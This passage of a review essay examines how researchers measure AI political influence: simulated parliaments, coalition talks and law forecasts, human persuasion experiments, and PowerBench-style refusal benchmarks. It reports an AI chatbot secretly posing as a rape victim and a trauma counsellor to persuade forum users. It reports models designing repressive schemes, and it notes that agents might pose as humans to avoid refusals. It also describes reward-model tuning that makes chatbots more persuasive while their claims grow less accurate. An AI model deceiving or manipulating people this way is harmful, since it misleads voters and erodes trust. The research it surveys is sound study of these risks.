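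Swapping the country names is a good design because any difference between a model's answers to two versions of the same scenario must come from the names. The averages by country are harder to interpret because countries do not all face the same set of questions. A scenario about a border dispute can only involve neighbours, and one about a naval blockade can only involve states with access to the sea. Jensen and colleagues also note that the test has no ground truth. A model that chose force 45% of the time might be reckless, or the scenarios might contain many cases in which an experienced diplomat would choose force too. They suggest putting the same questions to foreign policy professionals. Until somebody does so, the figures show that models disagree with each other, but not which model gives better advice. That disagreement is reason enough to test a model before a foreign ministry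 uses it.

### Parliaments and coalitions

Votes provide a measure of success that advice lacks. *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,225 European Parliament records from 2009 to 2022, each with the issue, debate, resolution and votes. A language model reads the positions of two, four or six parties and drafts a resolution meant to pass. The researchers varied the parties, their seats and the voting rule to create 28,620 scenarios.

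A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, then estimates what share of each party would vote for the draft, and a program weights the shares by seats. In the paper's example, the Greens hold 50% of the seats, the centre-right EPP and the left-wing GUE/NGL 20% each, and the Eurosceptic EFD 10%. The draft gets the votes of 50% of the Greens, 90% of the EPP, 70% of the GUE/NGL and 30% of the EFD. In total it gets 60% of the votes (0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 30), enough for a simple majority but not a two-thirds majority.

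The two best models that reason step by step before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 87 to 93% of resolutions under simple majority and 52 to 63% under the two-thirds rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested a crude alternative that adopts the largest party's position word for word. With two parties, it passed 80% of resolutions by simple majority, a higher rate than three of the six models achieved. With six parties, it passed 73%, and every model did better. So the models do find compromises, but part of a high pass rate can come from copying the largest party's position.

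The models' own drafts leaned the same way. The drafts that succeeded usually had the largest party's support, and the models were poor at assembling a majority from smaller parties. Their results also tracked how the real parties fared, even though the researchers had assigned seats at random. Drafts that picked a party's position at random showed no such pattern, which suggests that the models learned it in training.

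All of these results depend on the simulated vote. On about 41,800 past votes, the estimates correlated at 0.83 with the real results. But GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included information about those votes, so some of the agreement could come from memorization. This is less of a concern in the comparison with human annotators, which used 100 new resolutions written by language models. The model's scores differed from the annotators' by an average of 1.61 points on a scale from 0 to 9. Half of the annotators had a background in AI and half were law students, so this comparison shows only how closely the model agrees with educated readers about how politicians would vote. Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to simulate the European Parliament.

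Coalition talks are a harder case, because the parties must bargain over a whole programme. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Ordinary chatbots are too agreeable for this, so the team trained three copies of Google's Gemma 3 on the manifestos of the three parties that formed the real government: the nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. They trained each copy first to speak as its party, then to prefer partisan answers over neutral ones. The copies negotiated on 22 policy areas for four rounds, with another copy of the N-VA model as "formateur", the broker who drafts the agreement.

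The researchers ran the talks three times and compared the provisions with the agreement the real parties signed. On average, 9.9% of the simulated provisions were present in the real agreement, 35.9% were partly present and 54.2% were absent. The share present was highest in education, at 23.2%. In finance and budget it was 1.1%, largely because the models invented sums and deadlines. One draft promised 1.15% of national income for education, a target that appeared in no manifesto or agreement.

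The most useful result is that provisions with no basis in the manifestos matched the outcome of the real talks least well. Van Mulders and colleagues had another language model trace every provision back to the manifestos, and it found no basis for 28.9% of them. These provisions scored 0.16 on a realization index that counts a full match as 1 and a partial match as a half, compared with 0.37 for provisions that combined several parties' promises and 0.33 for promises that survived intact. A user could therefore discard the least reliable provisions before knowing how the real talks ended.

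Van Mulders and colleagues also report that the N-VA had the most influence in all three runs, with 40% of the total, as one would expect of the largest party. The simulation's design partly produced this result, because the formateur was a copy of the N-VA model and received figures on each party's voting power. The researchers chose this arrangement after an untrained formateur had favoured moderate parties. The 9.9% is also hard to interpret, because the paper gives no score for a simpler method, such as copying promises out of the manifestos, and no expert checked the labels, all of which came from a language model.

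### Predicting what a law will do

Researchers can also have a system predict what happens to a real law instead of drafting one. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,233 laws, bills and other policy instruments, nearly all about AI, and reconstructs the situation in which each was introduced. Lobbying disclosures, voting records and company filings show what the organisations concerned had done before. A model then predicts whether the measure will pass, which of 34 kinds of stakeholder it will affect, and whether it will help or harm each one. For the main results, the researchers compare these predictions with official outcomes and with labels that human annotators based on cited evidence.

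Raw accuracy would be misleading because most bills fail. Of the 558 AI-related bills that Le and colleagues found in six US Congresses, 14 had become law, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would be right about 97% of the time. They instead use balanced accuracy, which averages a forecaster's accuracy on measures that passed and its accuracy on measures that failed, so always predicting failure scores 50%.

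A model given only the text of the bill reached 80%, and adding the dated events that led up to the bill raised this to 89%. But a simple rule based only on jurisdiction reached 86%, because the collection contains mostly adopted measures from some places and mostly failed ones from others. Only the three-point difference between 86% and 89% could reflect political understanding.

Le and colleagues used the predictions of who gains and who loses to compare ways of simulating politics. In one version, a single model considers the measure and all the stakeholders together. In another, a separate simulated agent answers for each stakeholder. The single model had a macro-F1 score of 0.77, and the separate agents scored 0.65. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a model identifies gains and losses. Letting the agents talk to each other for three rounds raised their score to 0.70. When asked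 whether a measure affected them at all, the separate agents said yes far too often, although a typical measure affects only about five of the 34 kinds of stakeholder.

Simulating the participants made the forecasts worse. Le and colleagues accept this but value the simulation for showing who might lobby or join forces with whom. In their example, simulated versions of the chipmaker NVIDIA and Microsoft each proposed, without seeing the other's message, to cooperate on a US programme that gives researchers access to computing power. The simulation identified the right participants, since both companies did contribute, NVIDIA $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. But it was wrong about the arrangement, because they made separate commitments to a government programme, along with other firms, and struck no deal with each other.

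### Whether simulated politicians behave like real ones

The pricing test works because its designers wrote the demand formula and can solve it. Nobody has a formula for the best coalition agreement, so a political simulation has to use simulated people instead. It is fair to ask why anyone should trust them.

Researchers have often judged simulations of people by whether they seem believable. Le and colleagues cite a review by Larooij and Törnberg (2025) of 35 studies that used language models as simulated people, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone. This is a weak standard for language models in particular, since they produce plausible text whether or not it is true. Le and colleagues also cite findings that role-playing models converge on the same opinions too readily and misrepresent the groups they are meant to represent.

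Correcting one of these faults can produce the opposite one. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, Le and colleagues gave ten agents positions based on the public record and let them lobby each other. The agents sent 270 messages, none of which changed any agent's position. A related simulation with 13 agents produced 77 coalitions for joint action, none of which included both an American and a Chinese participant. When the researchers instructed the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included participants from both countries. Le and colleagues rightly attribute the difference to the instruction. An analyst who wanted to know whether the two countries could reach a deal could therefore have got either answer, depending on the prompt.

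The designers' best reply is to score simulations against the historical record instead of judging them by how they read. Le and colleagues do this with laws, Van Mulders and colleagues do it with the Flemish agreement, and Zhang and colleagues compare their simulated votes with those of the European Parliament. This is a large improvement because it allows a simulation to fail. *Digital Pantheon* missed more than half the time by this standard. But each case has only one historical outcome. The Flemish parties might have signed a different agreement if the talks had lasted another week, and a simulation that produced that agreement would get no credit.

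A more serious limit is that a model's training data may include the outcome. A model trained in 2025 has probably been trained on reports of which bills passed in 2024, so it may reproduce those results even if the prompt leaves them out. GPS-BENCH presents one of its passage scores, 96%, only as an upper bound because information about the outcome affects it so much. Its main forecasts come from a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data end in September 2021, tested on measures from 2024 onwards. This largely solves the problem, but the results then describe a model that nobody would use for this purpose today.

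Testing a current model fairly requires measures decided after its training ended. These are scarce, especially failed ones, because a bill's adoption is known at once but its failure may not be official until the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. Le and colleagues found only three failed measures recent enough to qualify: one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. They therefore left a test of predicting passage using only such recent measures out of their main results. They also set aside 68 dated predictions about measures still pending, which they plan to score after the current US Congress adjourns on 3 January 2027.

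## The case for measuring influence by experiments on people

A simulated parliament may vote differently from a real one, because a language model generates its members' votes. Some researchers avoid this problem by using real people. They regard influence as a change in what somebody believes or does, so they measure it by having an AI system try to change people's minds and checking whether it succeeds. The system cannot have memorised the outcomes, because its training data were collected before the experiment.

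Measuring the effect of a persuasive conversation requires a control group, because people's answers can change between two surveys anyway. Some people answer differently on different occasions, and some reconsider because a survey raised the subject. Suppose that average agreement with a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 45 to 60 among people who talk to a persuasive chatbot, and from 45 to 47 among people who chat about gardening. The effect of the persuasion is the difference between the two increases, 13 points. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, so changes that would have happened anyway cancel out. The 13-point average doesn't measure how many people changed sides, since everybody may have moved by 13 points, or 13 people in 100 may have moved all the way from 0 to 100.

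### From parity to a lead

Earlier experiments tended to find AI and people about equally persuasive. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, though AI was worse at changing what people intended to do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, reports that a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies of language models also found no significant difference. The first meta-analysis appeared in 2023 and the second covers models from 2025 or earlier, so both are out of date.

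The strongest evidence that AI has since moved ahead of human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It reports four preregistered experiments (the researchers published their plans before collecting data) with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers released the study in June 2026 and have since added a follow-up survey.

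In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. A program then connected them at random to a human persuader or an AI system for a text conversation, without telling them which. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to supply facts and evidence. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, so that the effect of chatting with an AI would not count as persuasion. Participants could leave after two exchanges, but the median conversation had six and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, participants rated the position again.

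Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled human opponents as well as random laypeople. The 132 random laypeople came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 87 selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions and were paid to research them, for about eight hours each on average. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

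| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The margin of error on each lead is about 1.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. AI also led on all ten issues. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The best individual human, a debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average.

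The experiments used written conversations between strangers. Debaters and canvassers presumably owe much of their skill to speaking, and neither they nor the chatbots had the trust that a friend or family doctor starts with. The experiments therefore support a claim about typed conversation, which is also how people use chatbots and how many campaigns now contact voters.

Most of the effect was gone within a year. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments answered, a median of ten months after their conversation. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A campaign would gain much more from using such a system a week before an election than from using it the previous winter.

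### Why the AI systems won

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap. They first coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. Debaters could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters.

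In the second attempt, the researchers held the AI to human length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Because language models do not keep reliably to a word limit, the researchers recalculated the limit every day. If E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the sample already collected, the next limit is (E − pM)/(1 − p). For example, if the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 halfway through, its new limit is (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words, which would bring the final average down to 51.

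Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The AI also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, about 12 compared with about 37 before. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

The randomised comparison is good evidence that length and speed together produced the lead, but it can't separate their effects because the limits applied to both at once. The number of claims is a likely reason for the lead, but the evidence for this is weaker, since nobody assigned the number of claims at random and a longer message also has room for more of everything else.

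For hazard assessment, the result without limits on the chatbot matters more, because someone trying to sway voters would have no reason to slow it down. But uplift depends on how persuasive the best alternative to the chatbot is, and the experiment may have understated this by restricting the human persuaders. To keep out AI-written text, the platform disabled copying and pasting and did not let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could send far more facts per minute than these persuaders did.

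### Twenty-one pence

The fourth experiment measured donations, because moving a slider on a survey costs participants nothing. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, which had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, a ratio of 3.2. The current version of the paper describes AI as more than three times as effective, while an earlier version, which Linch quotes, put it at "nearly 3x". The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, which would make the AI anywhere from 14 times to less than twice as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is a much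 more precise estimate, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

Linch objects that the study overstates its result, since fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations. The objection is fair, and participants were also giving away a bonus they had only just received. The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but not that it would hold for a monthly direct debit or a vote. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

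### What makes a model persuasive

The instruction to supply facts came from an earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political positions, to find out which features of a model make it persuasive.

| Change to the AI system | Gain in persuasive effect |
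|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power for the initial training | 1.59 points |
| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different later training | 3.50 points |
| Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 points |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.43 points |

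The third change shows how cheaply someone could build a persuasive system. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model", which predicts how much a reply will persuade the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small Llama model that anyone can download from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to its persuasiveness, and its scores on mathematics or code presumably are too. The small gain from personal information suggests that tailoring arguments to individuals, a widespread worry about AI in politics, matters less than the arguments themselves.

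GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were also more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, by about 3 and 3.6 points respectively. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but the newer study is much larger. A benchmark that scores single pieces of writing would probably underestimate how persuasive these systems are.

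Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the models' claims accurate overall. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

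The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it produced more inaccurate claims but did not persuade more people. David Rand, an author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Listeners were also poor at detecting false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much the listener thought the other party had made things up.

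### Elections and advertisements

The other large study of December 2025, published in *Nature*, tested persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. More than 6,000 people took part (Polskie Radio, 2025). The health news site The Doctor Will See You Now reported that, in the American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. These effects are much smaller than those on policy questions. The studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but people are probably harder to persuade about a presidential candidate than about a policy such as planning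 law.

Chatbots persuaded participants more effectively with facts than with talk about the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, but they made some false claims despite instructions to be truthful. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and what people believe about a chatbot can affect how well it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting economic misconceptions among people who had been given reason to think it was partisan.

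The 3.9-point effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But those advertisements were tested on different audiences in separate experiments, and a fair comparison needs to test AI and advertisements in the same experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made this comparison in the United States in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments and measured the share of people who ended up on the persuader's side.

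Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents rose by 13.5 percentage points over a placebo after a video of 30 to 60 seconds, and by 20.3 points after conversations with AI. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. This gave effects of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for AI. The immigration result is firmer. The earlier study, which used an older Claude model, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. However, a conversation in which the chatbot writes over 600 words takes much more attention than a minute of video, and a campaign also has to consider reach and cost.

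In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first with 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. These figures average over two prompts, and the choice of prompt changes the order. When simply told to persuade, GPT-5 scored 20.4 points and Claude 17.4. When told to rely on information, GPT-5 scored 11.0 and Claude 20.3. Each reaches about 20 points with its better prompt, so the two are equally capable.

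This also complicates the finding that facts are what persuade people. The instruction came word for word from the *Science* study, but it brought no overall gain here. How heavily a conversation was rated as relying on sources and numbers had no clear relation to how much people's views changed. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, correlated most strongly with that change, though a chatbot may do this mostly when the listener already seems to agree. The British experiments provide stronger evidence about the role of information because they randomised both instructions and message length. Still, a benchmark that used a single prompt for every model could badly misjudge some models.

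### What it takes to run them

A set of questions could not have produced these results. A grader can judge whether an argument looks persuasive, but not how much it would sway someone who disagrees, whether the change would last, or whether it would lead the person to give money. Linch compares two results for GPT-4o. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments against those of users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, it scored at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly used the model on the forum itself, it reached about the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. The comparison is imperfect because the model was free to invent a life story in the second case, but ratings could evidently miss much of a model's influence.

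Experiments on people need large samples because people vary so much. Suppose opinions after a conversation differ from predictions with a standard deviation of 20 points. With n people in each of two groups, the margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × 20 × √(2/n). With 100 people per group, the margin is 5.5 points, which is too large to detect the debaters' deficit of 4.6. With 1,000 per group, it is about 1.8 points, and halving that would take 4,000. The British team aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group.

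Participants earned about £12 an hour. If each of the 18,978 conversations took a quarter of an hour, participants' pay would have cost roughly £57,000, before counting surveys, prizes, debaters at £30 an hour and canvassers at £140. Wan and colleagues' synthetic queries cost far less. The four experiments also ran from October 2025 to May 2026, which is a long time for a safety test if a developer wants to release a model next month. Chen and colleagues had to run their second experiment within three months of the first because a new generation of models had come out.

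More funding would not remove the ethical limits on these experiments. Ethics committees approved the British studies, and participants gave informed consent. These requirements rule out much of what a malicious user would do, such as posing as a friend for half a year or targeting people in distress. The Zurich researchers did not obtain consent, and their chatbot posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but in some ways more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion will not ask permission either. A safety institute cannot run experiments without consent, so its results may underestimate what an unscrupulous user could achieve.

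The data from these experiments are themselves a hazard. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example conversations but withheld the rest, partly to protect personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each participant's views changed could help someone train a more persuasive model. The reward model in the *Science* study was built from this kind of data.

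## The case for measuring whom a model will help

In the persuasion experiments, the chatbots argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, and the best of them were about equally skilled. When rivals can all use equally good systems, the outcome depends more on whether the systems help each side equally and which requests they refuse. Some researchers therefore think the political hazard depends less on a system's capability than on its propensity to assist some bids for power and refuse others.

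Martorell and colleagues base their argument for this view on scale. People often ask AI assistants for practical advice, and some of it concerns power, such as how to win a promotion that would displace their manager. A bias too small to notice in one conversation could shift the distribution of power if it recurs across very many. The effect could also compound, because people who gain power can use it to gain more, including by writing the rules.

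A model's refusal also matters because it may be the only one a ruler faces. Rulers who want to spy on their critics have always needed clerks and technicians, some of whom might say no, but they no longer need those people's consent if software can do the work. According to Martorell and colleagues, Anthropic states that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI states that its models should not erode civic participation. Outsiders can check such commitments by sending requests to the models and counting refusals, which is far cheaper than an experiment on people.

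Earlier work on AI and power mostly concerned power that models might seek for themselves. The best-known example is MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark that puts AI agents into text-based games and measures how much they behave unethically, for instance by seeking power, to earn a higher score. It remains relevant to systems that act on their own, but it does not measure what a model does when a person asks for help taking power from somebody else.

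### PowerBench

Martorell and colleagues published PowerBench in October 2026 to measure this. They define power as a person's ability to get the outcomes they want, for example by controlling resources, decisions or what other people can do. A request is power-shifting if fulfilling it could change how power is divided between the user and another party. PowerBench has three types of power-shifting request, along with control requests that don't change anyone's power.

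| Request type | User's power | Other party's power | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | Rises | Unchanged | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | Unchanged | Falls | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | Rises | Falls | 23.6% |
| Control | Unchanged | Unchanged | 20.3% |

A hypothetical trader who wants help getting a stall at a new market is seeking self-empowerment. If she wants the council to close a rival's stall and leave the space empty, the request is for disempowerment. If she wants the rival's stall for herself, it is a power grab. A cautious assistant might decline the control requests for reasons unrelated to power. Examples include requests for a cover story to use in private life, a piece of violent fiction, or an explanation of how a type of scam works.

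The English dataset has 576 power-shifting requests and 192 controls. To keep the types comparable, the researchers chose 192 combinations of four features and had language models write one request of each type for every combination. People and AI systems then checked the requests. The four features are the kind of power at stake (such as wealth, rank or legal standing), the setting, the size of the other party (an individual, a group or a society), and how powerful the user already is. Each request is a single message of roughly 100 words that ends by asking for help. It gives no motive and proposes no method, so the method cannot be the reason for a refusal.

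In one of the power grabs, the chair of a national records commission wants to take the authority to settle disputed facts from a citizens' assembly. Of the 24 models in the study, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, 18 refused to help. Each model answered each request once, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another language model judged the answers, counting one as a refusal if it contained nothing significant that would advance the user's goal. Partial help with warnings did not count as a refusal.

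All 24 models refused power grabbing more often than disempowerment, and disempowerment more often than self-empowerment. The refusal rate for power grabs is 6.0 percentage points higher than the other two power-shifting rates combined (3.1 + 14.5 = 17.6), with an uncertainty interval of 1.1 to 11.0 points. Martorell and colleagues suggest that models may object to power flowing to someone who is willing to take it from others. This is possible, but each type of request uses different stories, so models may refuse power grabs more often because those stories sound worse.

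Models refused 13.8% of requests to help with a power grab at an individual's expense, rising to 41.3% when it was at a society's expense. The controls showed no such trend, so the models were not just reacting to any mention of a large population. This is reassuring because a power grab at a whole society's expense could do the most harm. Models were also more reluctant than average to help with power-shifting requests set in government.

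It is harder to say whether 41.3% is too low. The requests involve no illegal means, and many legitimate ambitions count as power grabs under this definition. For example, someone who runs against a sitting mayor can win only if the mayor loses, and a model that refused to help challengers would protect incumbents. PowerBench measures how often models refuse, but judging whether they refuse often enough requires deciding which requests deserve help.

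The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%. Models that often refused one type of request also tended to refuse the others, including the controls, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.88. Much of the difference between models is therefore general caution, and ranking them by refusal rate would reveal little about politics. The range still matters for hazard assessment because a user needs only one willing model. The records chair could have taken his request to any of the six models that did not refuse, so refusal by the other 18 reduces his uplift only if those six give much worse advice.

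### The same request from a different user

Comparing a model's responses to different versions of the same request removes the effect of its general caution. Martorell and colleagues changed the identities of the user and the other party in the requests and kept the rest of the story as close as possible to the original. In the nationality versions, the instructions sent with the request gave the user's country, and the request gave the other party's nationality. The countries were the United States, China, and others that the researchers classed as aligned with one of the two or neutral.

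The average differences were small. When the researchers pooled requests between the United States and China with requests between their respective allies, swapping the two sides changed the refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for any type of request. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the researchers also looked at just the requests on which a model's verdict changed. If b requests changed from help to refusal and c changed from refusal to help, their measure is (b − c)/(b + c). It ranges from −1 to 1 and is zero when changes in both directions are equally common.

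On this measure, individual models were more biased than chance would explain on power-shifting requests, but not on the controls. As a group, the models were also more willing to help others take or reduce Americans' power than to help American users do the same to others. When nobody would lose power, they slightly favoured American users. China had no overall advantage or disadvantage. In one request about a university lab group, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused an American user who wanted a Chinese group to lose power, but helped when the nationalities were reversed. Three of the 24 models refused the first version and one refused the second.

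American and Chinese models leaned the same way, so bias toward the developer's country does not explain the results. The China-aligned countries in the study are poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the US-aligned ones, and the models may have been responding to those conditions rather than to geopolitical alignment. Given the size of the differences by nationality, the results are better evidence that this kind of bias can be measured than that it affects anyone's power.

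The effect was larger when the user claimed to be an AI agent. The researchers rewrote 504 of the power-shifting requests and all the controls to include this claim, leaving out requests about health because they don't apply to an agent. The odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) roughly doubled for each of the three power-shifting types and rose by 43% for the controls. When the verdict on a power-shifting request changed, it changed towards refusing the agent 71 to 76% of the time, a score of 0.42 to 0.53 on the measure above. More capable models showed more of this bias.

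People who worry about AI systems gaining power may well approve of this reluctance, but an agent can easily get around it by not mentioning that it is an agent. Martorell and colleagues point out that the bias could give agents an incentive to pose as humans. The comparison is also slightly uneven, since the original requests never identify the user as human.

Some models' refusal rates varied widely by language. Ling-3.0-flash refused 26.0% of power-shifting requests in Swahili and 6.1% in French, while Grok 4.3 refused 35.1% in English and 19.3% in Chinese. The pattern varied by model, so the differences mostly averaged out across models. The differences were about as large for the controls, which suggests that safety training carries over unevenly between languages, whatever the subject.

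These figures come from models with reasoning switched off, which is probably their most serious limit, because many AI systems now reason by default. Martorell and colleagues reran eight of the models with reasoning switched on, at two levels of effort. At the higher level, the odds of refusal fell to 0.21 times their original value. A refusal rate of 50% (odds of 1) would therefore fall to about 17% (odds of 0.21). The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.3's refusal rate for power grabs fell by 41 percentage points, but the rates for three other models changed by one point or less. The published refusal rates may therefore be well above what users of some models experience, and nobody has yet measured how reasoning affects the biases.

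The requests are also single messages, so the results cover only a model's first answer, not what a persistent user could get from it. A single model judge graded everything. It matched the majority of human annotators on 88% of 60 English transcripts, about as well as could be expected given how often the annotators disagreed with each other. PowerBench does not measure whether anyone gained or lost power, and a model that willingly gives the records chair useless advice still counts as helping him.

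### Openly authoritarian requests

Most of PowerBench's requests are ones a reasonable person might make, but Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, tested requests that few people would defend. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, he describes 138 scenarios based on the methods of historical authoritarian governments, adapted to AI and extended to technology companies. They include building a mass surveillance system, spreading strategic disinformation, and using a company's data to find and target its critics. He gave the scenarios to five models in March 2026. Other language models scored each answer from 1 to 5 for resistance, and he counted answers scoring 4 or 5 as refusing or meaningfully resisting the harmful part of the request.

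Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. GPT-5.4 declined to build a facial-recognition system for disrupting protests and identifying their organisers. Grok designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts, and DeepSeek devised a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content. The models generally resisted less when a request's purpose was less explicit, even those that had resisted every direct request.

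Small scoring errors cannot explain differences this large. The exact rates are less certain, because Hall had not yet checked the model judges against human raters or submitted the work for peer review. He did rotate the judges so that no model graded its own answers. All five models have since had successors, so the results describe early 2026. They show that, when all five were among the leading systems, some developers had trained their models to refuse openly repressive requests and others had not.

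An earlier benchmark, *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025), showed a similar spread. It contains 585 prompts about seven kinds of harm, including censorship, surveillance and political manipulation, referring to 34 countries and to events since the 1830s. According to an automated classifier, the small open model Mistral-7B complied with 49.4% of the prompts on political manipulation, GPT-4o with 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4 with none. On propaganda, the figures were 59.5%, 20.3% and 5.4%. The benchmark leaves out requests that could plausibly be innocent, which makes a refusal easier to interpret than in PowerBench but removes the cases where a careful official or adviser would most want to know how a model behaves.

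Stacity, another benchmark, is meant to test whether a model would contribute to lock-in, either on its own or by helping someone else. Lock-in is a situation in which some feature of society, such as a regime, becomes almost impossible to change. The benchmark's 489 questions are statements that a model answers with yes or no. Some come from existing evaluations, and a language model wrote the others. The answers are easy to score, but a model's answer about what it would do is weaker evidence than its response to an actual request.

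### Whether a model should refuse a government

Hall scores resistance as the better result, but he also asks whether people should want models to resist when the user is an official. That question had arisen in practice shortly before his test, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had drawn red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the head of the US defence department, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

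The argument for refusal assumes that people will hand over a lot of work to AI. If models do a growing share of a government's work without any values of their own, they will serve a bad ruler as readily as a good one. On this view, developers should measure authoritarian tendencies in their models and train them out. Hall adds that nobody seriously argues a model should design an apparatus of repression on request.

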